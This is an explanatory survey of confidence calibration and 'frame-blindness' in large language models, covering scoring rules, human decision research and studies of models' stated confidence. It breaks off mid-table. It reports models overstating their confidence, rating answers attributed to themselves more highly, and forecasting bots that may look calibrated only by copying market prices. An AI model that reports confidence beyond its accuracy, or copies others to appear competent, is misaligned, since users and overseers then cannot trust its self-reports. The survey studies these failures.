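# Calibration of self-models and frame-blindness in large language models

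## Confidence, self-models and frames

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers start with a base model, which only predicts text, and then put it through post-training, the further training that turns it into an assistant. Besides what it has absorbed about the world, such a model carries some information about itself: which questions it can answer, which tasks it can finish, how often it turns out to be right. Whatever in the model lets it predict its own knowledge, abilities and behaviour is its self-model. The word implies nothing about consciousness. (A spam filter that kept a running tally of its own mistakes would have a crude self-model.)

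Users mostly see a language model's self-model in the confidence it states. An assistant that gives a diagnosis 80% confidence is making a claim about itself as well as about the patient, and anyone with enough cases can check that claim. The model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds average accuracy.

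A model can have good confidence scores and still be frame-blind. Every task comes with a frame, which is the set of assumptions that determine what the task is, what is real or permitted in it, and which answers count as possible. Frame-blindness means working inside a frame without considering that it may be wrong, even when evidence against it is available. For example, suppose a programmer asks a model to find the bug in a script, but the real problem is a corrupted input file. The model may be right that line 40 is the most likely source of the error, given that the script has a bug, and still miss the real problem. The term "frame-blindness" comes from decision research, the study of how people make choices, and is not established in machine learning.

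### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so on a multiple-choice question an evaluator can simply look up the probability of "B" and treat it as the model's confidence in B.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method fails for free text. Many strings can express the same answer. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "the French capital" split the probability of a single answer, so each string looks less likely than the answer is. Post-training and the settings for choosing the next token also skew the token probabilities. And the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can add up the probability of all the correct ones.

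The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model states in words or digits, and an evaluator can collect it without access to the model's internals. However, the stated number is itself generated text and is not guaranteed to match the process that produced the answer. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told models that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The models stated this probability correctly when asked, but the token probabilities from which they drew their simulated flips did not match it. Two confidence figures for one model on one question can therefore disagree, so a calibration result is specific to the method used to obtain the figure.

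A third source is agreement between repeated samples. The evaluator asks the model the same question twenty times and groups the replies that mean the same thing. If fourteen of the twenty replies are "Paris", the confidence in Paris is 70%. For a long reply, the evaluator can break the text into factual claims and score each one. Sampling twenty replies takes twenty times as much compute as sampling one. The method also measures only consistency, so a popular misconception that the model has firmly absorbed will appear in all twenty replies and get a confidence of 100%.

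Most tests measure confidence in an answer that already exists, but a model that must decide whether to start a task needs in-advance confidence, an estimate of its chance of success made before the attempt. This estimate is harder to make because there is no draft answer to inspect. Hu and colleagues call errors in this kind of self-assessment metacognitive miscalibration. An overconfident model fails to call a search tool that it needs, while an underconfident one calls a tool for a question it could answer without it.

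They also separate confidence, the chance that one specific answer is correct, from uncertainty, the spread of belief over all the possible answers. The first helps a user decide whether to accept an answer. The second bears more on abstention, when a model declines to answer or states that it does not know. (Hu and colleagues stretch "calibration" well beyond stated confidence, to cover things like a model's narrow range of story plots. The narrower sense is the one with standard measures.)

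### Scoring confidence

Weather forecasting is the textbook example of good calibration. *Managing Overconfidence* (Russo and Schoemaker, MIT Sloan Management Review, 1992) reproduces a record in which US Weather Service forecasters predicted a 30% chance of rain 15,536 times, and it rained almost exactly 30% of the time. Their forecasts matched the actual frequency of rain along the whole scale except at the top, where it rained after only 90% of 100% forecasts.

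For a language model, an evaluator does the same comparison and boils it down to one number. Take twenty answers. The model gives 90% confidence to ten of them and gets seven right; it gives 60% to the other ten and gets six right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, with each group weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\bigr| = \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.7-0.9| + \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.6-0.6| = 0.10$$

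Here $n_g$ is the number of answers in a group and $N$ is the total number of answers. In this example, overconfidence equals the expected calibration error, since average confidence is 75% and accuracy is 65%, a difference of 10 percentage points. The two measures differ when a model is overconfident in one group and underconfident in another, because those errors cancel in the overall averages but add up in the expected calibration error.

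A model can have a low expected calibration error and still give uninformative confidence scores. For example, a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an error of zero, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. The ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination, and it is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect score is 1. The model that always gives 70% scores 0.5, which is chance level, because every pair is a tie.

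The twenty answers above do only slightly better. Pairing each of the 13 right answers with each of the 7 wrong ones makes 91 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 28 pairs and the lower in 18, and the other 45 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (28 + 22.5) / 91, or about 0.55. A model can also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. If it gives 99% confidence to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones, its AUROC is 1, but if half its answers are wrong, it is overconfident by 48.5 percentage points.

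The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over cases, and lower is better. In the example, a right answer at 90% costs 0.1² = 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.9² = 0.81; at 60% the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. So:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{7(0.01) + 3(0.81) + 6(0.16) + 4(0.36)}{20} = \frac{4.90}{20} = 0.245$$

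The reason for squaring is that it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the true chance of being right is $p$ and the model states $q$. With probability $p$ the cost is $(1-q)^2$, and with probability $1-p$ it is $q^2$. A little algebra turns the expected cost into

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term reaches its minimum of zero when $q = p$, and the second does not depend on what the model states, so overstating or understating confidence raises the average penalty. For the ten answers stated at 90% confidence, of which 70% were correct, the average penalty was 0.25. It would have been 0.21 if the model had stated 70%.

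If a score penalized the absolute rather than the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, a model trained to minimize that penalty would learn to overstate its confidence. At a true chance of 70%, stating 70% would give an average penalty of 0.42, while stating 100% would give only 0.30.

The term $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets bad Brier scores on coin-flip questions, and comparisons between models make sense only on the same questions. Discrimination lowers the average of this term. The model that always gives 70% scores 0.21. A second model with the same overall accuracy gives 95% to half its answers and 45% to the rest. If it is calibrated in each half, it scores about 0.15.

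### Frame blindness in people

All these measures compare an answer with an answer key, so they don't test whether the question was the right one to answer. Decision researchers had compared the two kinds of error, answering wrongly and answering the wrong question, well before language models existed.

Russo and Schoemaker's *Decision Traps*, which Publishers Weekly dates to 1989, lists ten common mistakes in decision-making. In the excerpt reprinted by the investor site GuruFocus, frame blindness is second, lack of frame control third and overconfidence fourth. Frame blindness means setting out to solve the wrong problem because of a mental framework, adopted "with little thought", that hides the best options or important objectives. Lack of frame control means failing to define the problem in more than one way, or being influenced too much by other people's frames. Lack of frame control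 is at least as relevant as frame blindness to an assistant that receives nearly all its frames from its users.

The framing effect and the frame problem have similar names but are separate ideas. The framing effect is a shift in people's choices or judgements when the same facts are worded differently. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) found that all eleven language models they tested respond to positive and negative rewording much as people do. The frame problem in classical AI is the difficulty of specifying for a logic-based program what an action leaves unchanged without listing every non-effect.

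Russo and Schoemaker's 1992 article defines metaknowledge as an appreciation of what one knows and does not know. The concept covers both errors because it includes the uncertainty of one's estimates and "the ambiguity inherent in our premises and world views". It is close to what a good self-model would provide. To test it, they asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true values of ten quantities. Of more than 2,000 people who took such a quiz, fewer than 1% were not overconfident. This kind of quiz tests only how well people judge the uncertainty of their estimates, and cannot show whether they have examined their premises.

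Studies of fault trees come closer. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches, usually with a last branch for everything else. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012) used one for a car that fails to start, and Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) gives the details. College students imagined 100 trips delayed by starting failures and estimated how many delays each branch accounted for. One group of 93 saw the full tree, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two smaller groups saw trees missing three of the named branches. The instructions warned every group that the named branches probably did not cover all the possibilities.

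Students who saw the tree without its branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief gave "all other problems" a 14.0% share, compared with 7.8% for the full tree. If they had been alert to what was missing, that share would have risen to 46.8%. Most of the missing share went to the remaining branches instead, with the battery rising from 26.4% to 43.2%. In a second study, people who saw a cut-down tree also judged starting failure as a whole less likely.

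Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Russo found the same thing in 1988 with hospitality managers and a fault tree for a restaurant. According to the notes to the MIT Sloan Management Review article, they removed six of the twelve causes in a branch.

| Who judged | What the tree left out | Share given to "all other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
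| 26 students | battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 car mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |
| Hospitality managers | six of twelve restaurant causes | 7% | 54% |

The students' answers have an innocent explanation, since someone who knows little about cars might reasonably assume that the diagram shows the main causes and leaves out only minor ones. But the mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, had no need to defer to a diagram. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a bit harsh given their own figures. The mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing share to "other", while students who saw the same cut-down tree moved roughly a sixth. Expertise inside a frame helps people notice its gaps, but only partly. These samples are small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*,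 a later study of this "pruning bias", likewise reports that people who knew more about the domain were less biased but still failed to adjust completely.

Warnings seem not to help, according to the MIT Sloan Management Review article, but making people add causes of their own does. In the restaurant study, the shortfall in "all other" fell from 46 points to 23 when managers listed two more causes, to 12 when they listed four, and to zero when they listed six. The article also reports that twelve financial officers gave 90% ranges for ten quantities in their own companies, and 78% of the ranges missed. Asked right afterwards how many would turn out wrong, the officers guessed 5.6 of the ten on average, far more than the one expected with 90% ranges. They knew they were overconfident but could not tell which ranges were wrong. In the terms of the previous section, they had some calibration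 about their judgements as a group but very little discrimination among them.

### Joining confidence and frame

Slovic and colleagues trace unwarranted certainty partly to people's failure to notice that their knowledge rests on assumptions "that are often quite tenuous". In one of their experiments, 30% of respondents gave odds of more than 50 to 1 to the false claim that homicides were more frequent than suicides in the United States. The researchers guess that this happened because homicides come to mind more easily. Such high odds might have been sensible if ease of recall were a reliable guide to frequency, but the respondents relied on that assumption without lowering their odds to allow for the chance that it was wrong.

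Elementary probability shows what the charge should be. The chance of being right is the chance that the frame is right times accuracy inside it, plus the chance that the frame is wrong times accuracy in that case:

$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{frame right}) \times a_{\text{in}} + P(\text{frame wrong}) \times a_{\text{out}}$$

Let a model be 95% accurate whenever its frame is right, let the frame be right 70% of the time, and let every answer from a wrong frame be wrong. Then the true figure is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0 = 66.5%. If the model states 95%, it is overconfident by 28.5 points, however careful its reasoning within the frame. (Zero is the harsh case. An answer can survive a bad frame by luck, or because it did not depend on the faulty assumption, and if a fifth of them do, the figure rises to 72.5%.)

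In 1976 the physicist John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power whom Slovic and colleagues quote, argued that the chance of a serious error in a reactor safety analysis is large enough to make the analysis's tiny accident probability meaningless. Suppose, for illustration, that an analysis puts the yearly risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it is badly wrong, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about eleven in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong, which the analysis left out.

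A model can therefore score well on calibration and still be frame-blind. If every question on a test has a sound frame, a model that states 95% can be right 95% of the time, with an expected calibration error of zero. In ordinary use, the chance that the frame is sound may be much lower than the test's 100%, and it is hard to estimate. An evaluator can count right answers against a key, but to count wrong frames someone must first think of the alternatives, which the people with the cut-down fault trees failed to do.

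Suppose the evaluator builds a test in which 30% of the frames are wrong. The model's expected calibration error jumps to 0.285, and its Brier score is 0.304. If developers then trained it to state 66.5% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would return to zero and its Brier score would improve to 0.223. But the model still couldn't tell which questions had wrong frames, so it would be just as frame-blind as before and its AUROC would stay at 0.5. A model that recognised the wrong frames, and gave its in-frame answers 95% confidence when the frame was sound and 0% when it was wrong, would have a Brier score of 0.033 and an AUROC of about 0.95.

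## A preregistered test of models' confidence

When the questions on a test have sound frames, checking a model's confidence is mostly counting correct answers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) checked eleven models this way on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing in advance to a set of planned analyses, which makes it harder to go looking for a striking result afterwards.

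Five of the models are marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six are "chat" models: GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All eleven date from 2024 or 2025, so they are well behind the best models of late 2026.

On most of the tests, the prompt asked for brief reasoning, then an answer, then a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, the model gave a probability for every option, and its confidence was the highest of these. These are all verbalized confidences. The plan also called for a comparison with token probabilities, but those can be misleading because once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is nearly certain to follow, even if the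 reasoning was shaky. For the three models that supplied token probabilities, stated confidence was usually better calibrated.

In one test, HaluEval, the prompt instead gave the model a passage, a question and a ready-made answer, falsely described the answer as the model's own, and asked only how likely it was to be correct. About half the answers had been deliberately fabricated. The model's responses therefore can't affect its "accuracy" on HaluEval, which is just the share of supplied answers that were true, 52%.

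The researchers also excluded 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases like "I'm not sure", because the study had no rule for scoring them. Some of those may have been the most honest replies in the study. The researchers kept only questions that every model answered in usable form, which cut the set of law school logic puzzles from 230 to 86.

### Overconfidence by model and test

Overall, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy was 79%, an overconfidence of 9 points. This gap depends heavily on the mix of tests. The table shows the average over the eleven models for each test, and the models at the two extremes.

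| Test | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) | Least overconfident | Most overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 58.6 | 84.0 | +25 | o3, −15 | Llama 3.1 8B, +55 |
| HaluEval (judging a given answer) | 52.1 | 68.9 | +17 | o3, +2 | Claude Sonnet 4, +44 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82.0 | 92.4 | +10 | o3, −3 | Llama 3.1 8B, +17 |
| LifeEval (predicting lifespans) | 53.4 | 60.6 | +7 | Claude Sonnet 4, −4 | Claude Haiku 3, +27 |
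| SciQ (science questions) | 96.2 | 91.0 | −5 | o3, −15 | Llama 3.1 8B, +3 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94.4 | 82.0 | −12 | o3, −22 | Llama 3.1 8B, +2 |

People are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The models were likewise underconfident on the two tests where they scored above 90% and overconfident on the rest. Their confidence did not follow their accuracy closely enough. For example, they were slightly more confident on BoolQ than on SciQ, even though they made several times as many mistakes on BoolQ.

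This is clearest in the logic puzzles, because the same 86 questions were easy for some models and hard for others. Four models (o3, DeepSeek-R1 and the two Gemini models) got over 95% right, while the other seven got between 29% and 45%. The two groups differ by 59 points in average accuracy but by only 16 in average confidence.

Claude Sonnet 4 is the most overconfident model on one test and the least overconfident on another, so it makes little sense to call a model "overconfident" without naming the task. o3 comes closest to being an exception, because it was underconfident on all four ordinary question-and-answer tests. Its stated confidence was between 75% and 83%, and it was right 86% to 98% of the time.

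*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which models took a graduate economics exam, found a similar insensitivity in the models' ratings of task difficulty. The models gave the very hardest tasks high ratings, but below that level their ratings barely tracked their own success rate.

### How LifeEval varies difficulty

Trivia questions and logic puzzles differ in many ways besides difficulty, including format, subject and number of options. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. In a typical question, the model guesses the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, and states how sure it is that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. The margin can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the starting age and sex also vary.

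No actual person needs to die for the researchers to score the reply. US Social Security life tables give $q_i$, the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. From these one can compute $S_i$, the chance that a person of the given sex and starting age lives to age $i$. A guess of $k$ years with a margin of $r$ is then right with probability

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

The difficulty of a question is 1 minus $p$ for the best possible guess. Across all the questions, the best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the eleven models came within four percentage points of that. Nearly all the models guessed well, but they differed in how accurately they estimated the odds.

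With a 1-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a 20-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the chance of being right was 92.0%. The last column below shows how much overconfidence grows as difficulty rises. A model whose confidence matched the true odds would score 0, and one that stated the same confidence at every margin would score about 1.

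| Model | True chance of being right (%) | Stated confidence (%) | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4 | 57.2 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 53.4 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5 | 53.1 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 59.8 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5 | 72.0 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0 | 79.8 | 1.00 |

Claude Haiku 3 was, in effect, about 80% sure of everything. The reasoning models did much better as a group, with an average slope of 0.17 against 0.73 for the chat models. (Gemini 2.5 Flash, which counts as a chat model in the study, had a slope of 0.19 and solved the logic puzzles as well as any reasoning model, so the label may be doing it an injustice.)

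One worry is that the life tables are public and some models have probably memorised them. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the written reasoning for signs of memorisation, and it found strong evidence in over 70% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect persists in the replies with no such evidence. The best case for real skill is Claude Sonnet 3.7, which showed strong evidence of memorisation in one reply out of 751 and had a calibration error of only 0.04.

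A more basic limitation is that LifeEval barely tests a self-model. The uncertainty in its questions comes from how much human lifespans vary, so a model can give the right confidence from mortality statistics, without any information about its own reliability. Trivia and logic puzzles are messier tests, but they require the model to estimate its own chance of error.

### Could noise produce the effect?

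Psychologists spent much of the 1990s arguing about whether the hard-easy effect in people is a bias. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, pointed to random error in judgement as a source of both overconfidence and underconfidence. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, went further and listed several ways the effect can appear in people with no bias.

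The simplest explanation for the hard-easy effect is luck. If someone has a 75% chance of answering any question correctly and always states 75%, they are perfectly calibrated. But they might by chance score 80%, 70%, 80% and 70% on four quizzes. They would then seem underconfident by 5 points on the quizzes that look easy and overconfident by 5 points on those that look hard. The effect appears because accuracy is used both to measure difficulty and to calculate overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy.

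Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009), put this in a general form:

$$\text{cov}(\text{accuracy},\ \text{confidence} - \text{accuracy}) = \text{cov}(\text{accuracy},\ \text{confidence}) - \text{var}(\text{accuracy})$$

A negative result is a hard-easy effect, and the result is always negative if confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Perfectly calibrated people meet this condition, and so does an undergraduate who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes. Merkle concluded that the effect alone is not evidence of how people arrive at their confidence.

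The ends of the scale also limit the direction of errors. If someone is certain to be right, any error in their reported confidence must be downward, and if they are guessing between two options, it must be upward from 50%.

Then there is the choice of questions. Say a person judges which of two countries has more people by picking the one they hear about more often, and this works for 80% of all pairs. They state 80%. A tester who likes surprising questions assembles a quiz on which the rule works only half the time, and the person now looks overconfident by 30 points, although 80% was the right figure for country pairs in general. When Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies that used two-option general knowledge questions, the hard-easy effect almost vanished once they controlled for luck and the ends of the scale. They also found a difference between representative and hand-picked questions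 that difficulty could not explain. (The debate did not end there. The same journal ran a critique of Erev and colleagues later that year, *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000).)

Luck mostly doesn't explain the language models' results. On a test of 86 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 5 points, and the accuracy gap on the logic puzzles was 59 points. LifeEval removes luck entirely, because the researchers computed both the difficulty and the score from the life tables. They had preregistered a plan to mark each guess simply as inside or outside the range, so departing from it made the test stronger.

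The upper limit of the scale better explains the underconfidence on SciQ and SAT-EN. Accuracy there is around 95%, so confidence can be too high by only about 5 points but too low by much more. HaluEval clearly uses hand-picked material, since the testers set the rate of false answers themselves.

LifeEval has no trick questions, but its average overconfidence still depends on how many 1-year and 20-year questions the testers include, so the slopes are more informative than the average. If the slopes came only from symmetric noise pulling confidence toward the middle of the scale, overconfidence should turn into underconfidence where the true chance is about 50%. A straight line through the 1-year and 20-year results crosses over at about 66% instead, so there seems to be some real overconfidence on top of the noise. It comes from the chat models, which overstated their chances by 14 points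 on average, while the reasoning models' average was about right.

Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, so their view is closer to the critics' than one might expect. LifeEval adds a way to measure how noisy the signal is. Merkle argued that everyone shows the effect, but on LifeEval, where the true odds are known, its size varies across models from almost zero to nearly the maximum.

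### Are weaker models more overconfident?

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of less competent people to overestimate their own ability. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) reports the same pattern in four models that each answered 6,000 questions from four standard benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Expected calibration error |
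|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 99.5 | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4 | 86.0 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9 | 97.9 | 0.272 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3 | 95.7 | 0.726 |

Three of the four models stated an average confidence between 95% and 100%. When confidence varies this little, overconfidence is roughly 98% minus accuracy, so the least accurate model must have the highest overconfidence. This is the hard-easy effect again, with weak models in place of hard tests. Kimi K2 was in fact a little less confident than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

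The pattern also depends on Kimi K2 alone. Among the other three models, the most accurate isn't the best calibrated. And Kimi K2's accuracy looks wrong, because it scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, where each question has four options and random guessing would get about 25%. That suggests a problem with the format or scoring of its replies more than a lack of knowledge.

Ghosh and Panday credit Claude Haiku 4.5 with adjusting its confidence to the question, because its confidence scores had the largest standard deviation, 41.0. But its scores averaged 86, and scores between 0 and 100 with that average can't have a standard deviation above 35. Either some of the recorded scores fall outside the scale or the reported standard deviation is wrong.

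To show more than the hard-easy effect, a study would have to compare weak and strong models at equal accuracy. Ghosh and Panday's results allow a rough comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 60% on TriviaQA and was overconfident by 40 points, while the weaker Flash model got 62% on MMLU and was overconfident by 35. LifeEval allows a proper comparison, and in it the older chat models are worse calibrated. Claude Haiku 3 was about as accurate as Claude Sonnet 3.7 but 27 points more confident. This is better evidence for a link between general ability and calibration than anything in the Dunning-Kruger study, though one unusual task isn't conclusive.

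More recent models still have large calibration errors on hard material. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to state their confidence after answering. Claude's calibration error was 0.08 on trivia, 0.11 on mathematics and 0.47 on logic puzzles, and GPT-5.4's was 0.19, 0.32 and 0.29. Calibration error has no sign, so these figures alone don't show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident.

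### Forecasting tournaments

Results from forecasting look much better for AI. The platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots (programs built around language models) and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots that season by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. A year earlier the gap was 20 points.

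On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. A gap of 20 points is roughly the difference between giving that outcome 60% and giving it 73%, while a gap of 0.26 points is roughly the difference between 60.0% and 60.2%.

As with the Brier score, forecasters maximise their expected score by stating what they believe. If an event has an 80% chance and a bot states 99%, the bot loses 43 points on average compared with stating 80%. A team that routinely made such errors could hardly tie with professionals. Milder overconfidence is harder to rule out. A team that states 88% when the true chance is 79%, the average error in Michael and colleagues' study, loses only about 3 points. It could make that up by being better informed, because the score reflects discrimination as well as calibration. Two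 equally overconfident teams would also tie, because the score is relative.

A good score also depends on the whole system, not just the language model inside it. In the spring season, Metaculus gave its own bots a summary of the news and a prompt to imagine how each outcome might come about and put extra weight on the status quo. Most of the winning bots average several forecasts, adjust the result and cap extreme probabilities, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. The team forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of the forecasts from ten such systems, which reduces the effect of individual errors.

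Some bots may look well calibrated because they copy other forecasts. On ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, AI has probably caught up with the best human forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On some of its questions, forecasters see a market price, which is already a decent probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 entrants, human or AI, had demonstrably beaten that price. A bot that copied it would look well calibrated without estimating anything. Metaculus, by contrast, hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

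Forecasting questions also come with their frames already checked, because someone has decided which event matters, listed the possible outcomes and defined exactly what counts as a yes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats it as an open problem how far the bots' success will carry over to less conventional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

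## The same answer judged as the model's own and as the user's

In Michael and colleagues' HaluEval test, the prompt falsely told each model that the supplied answer was its own, and the models were overconfident by 17 points. The models weren't also tested on the same answers attributed to someone else, so the result doesn't establish whether the label affected their confidence. Other researchers have since made that comparison, using a confidence measure from 2022.

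### P(True) and P(IK)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured two quantities, mainly in base models from the AI company Anthropic. The largest had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. The researchers had the model answer a question. Then they put the question and the answer into a new prompt, asked whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false, and measured the probability the model assigned to "(A)". The model only has to choose between two labels, so this works for free-text answers too.

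Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were correct much more often than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, mostly on questions with short answers.

Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models than when they came from larger ones. They also tended to rate their own answers as more plausible, which made those answers harder to judge than ones written by people. A model's wrong answers are likely to be ones that its own knowledge makes plausible, so the higher ratings need not reflect favouritism. These base models also had no explicit way to tell their own text from anyone else's.

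P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, is a model's confidence before it answers. To get it, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they put the question in the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They added a small extra output to the model and trained it to predict the label from the question alone.

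On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. It transferred unevenly to other tasks. On arithmetic its AUROC was 0.93, but its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 once the training included arithmetic. P(IK) was usually higher for sums the model got right than for those it got wrong, but the probabilities were miscalibrated. On predicting the last word of a passage, the Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 from always giving 50%.

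A model could also do well on P(IK) by learning which questions are hard for everybody. To check this, the researchers compared two similarly capable models trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so P(IK) seems to reflect at least a little information about the particular model.

### Calibration before and after post-training

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), post-training raised the expected calibration error of the model's token probabilities from 0.007 to 0.074 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A change in ability probably doesn't explain the increase, because the model did equally well on average before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams.

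Kadavath and colleagues had already seen poor calibration in a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer. They largely fixed it by changing one number, the temperature $T$. A model gives each option $k$ a raw score $z_k$, which it converts into a probability:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature evens out the probabilities without changing their order. If a model gives one option 97% and each of three others 1%, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the 97% to 68%. The same temperature worked on all three tests where it was tried, which suggests that post-training had exaggerated the differences between the options but had not destroyed the information in them.

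The same kind of repair still works. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets each post-trained model's temperature by matching its probabilities to those of its base model, without an answer key. On medical exam questions, this cut the calibration error of Gemma 3 27B from 0.30 to 0.03. An earlier version of the method, in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), cut GPT-4o's error from 0.21 to 0.07 using a small base model from a different company.

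### Moving the answer to the user's turn

Post-training also teaches a model to use a chat template, which consists of markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. Researchers can put any text in the assistant's turn, and the model will process it as if it had produced the text itself.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used this to vary who appears to have given an answer. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3). All six are open-weight (anyone can download their parameters), and each comes in a base and a post-trained version.

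The paper first checks how much of the increase in calibration error comes from the template. Measured with token probabilities on MMLU, the average error was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the post-trained models without the template, and 0.220 with it. About five sixths of the increase therefore came from post-training itself, which the paper calls instruction tuning. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73% over the same steps.

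In the main experiment, the researchers showed each model a question with an answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer was in the assistant's turn in one version and in the user's turn in the other. They measured confidence in three ways: P(True), a stated percentage, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers. On MMLU they tested all four options of every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong.

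The first four columns of numbers below give the average calibration error over the six models. The last column gives the rise in confidence when the answer moves from the user's turn to the assistant's.

| Method | Base model | Post-trained, no template | Answer in assistant's turn | Answer in user's turn | Rise in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 15.8 |
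| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 18.1 |
| Seven-step scale | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 26.8 |

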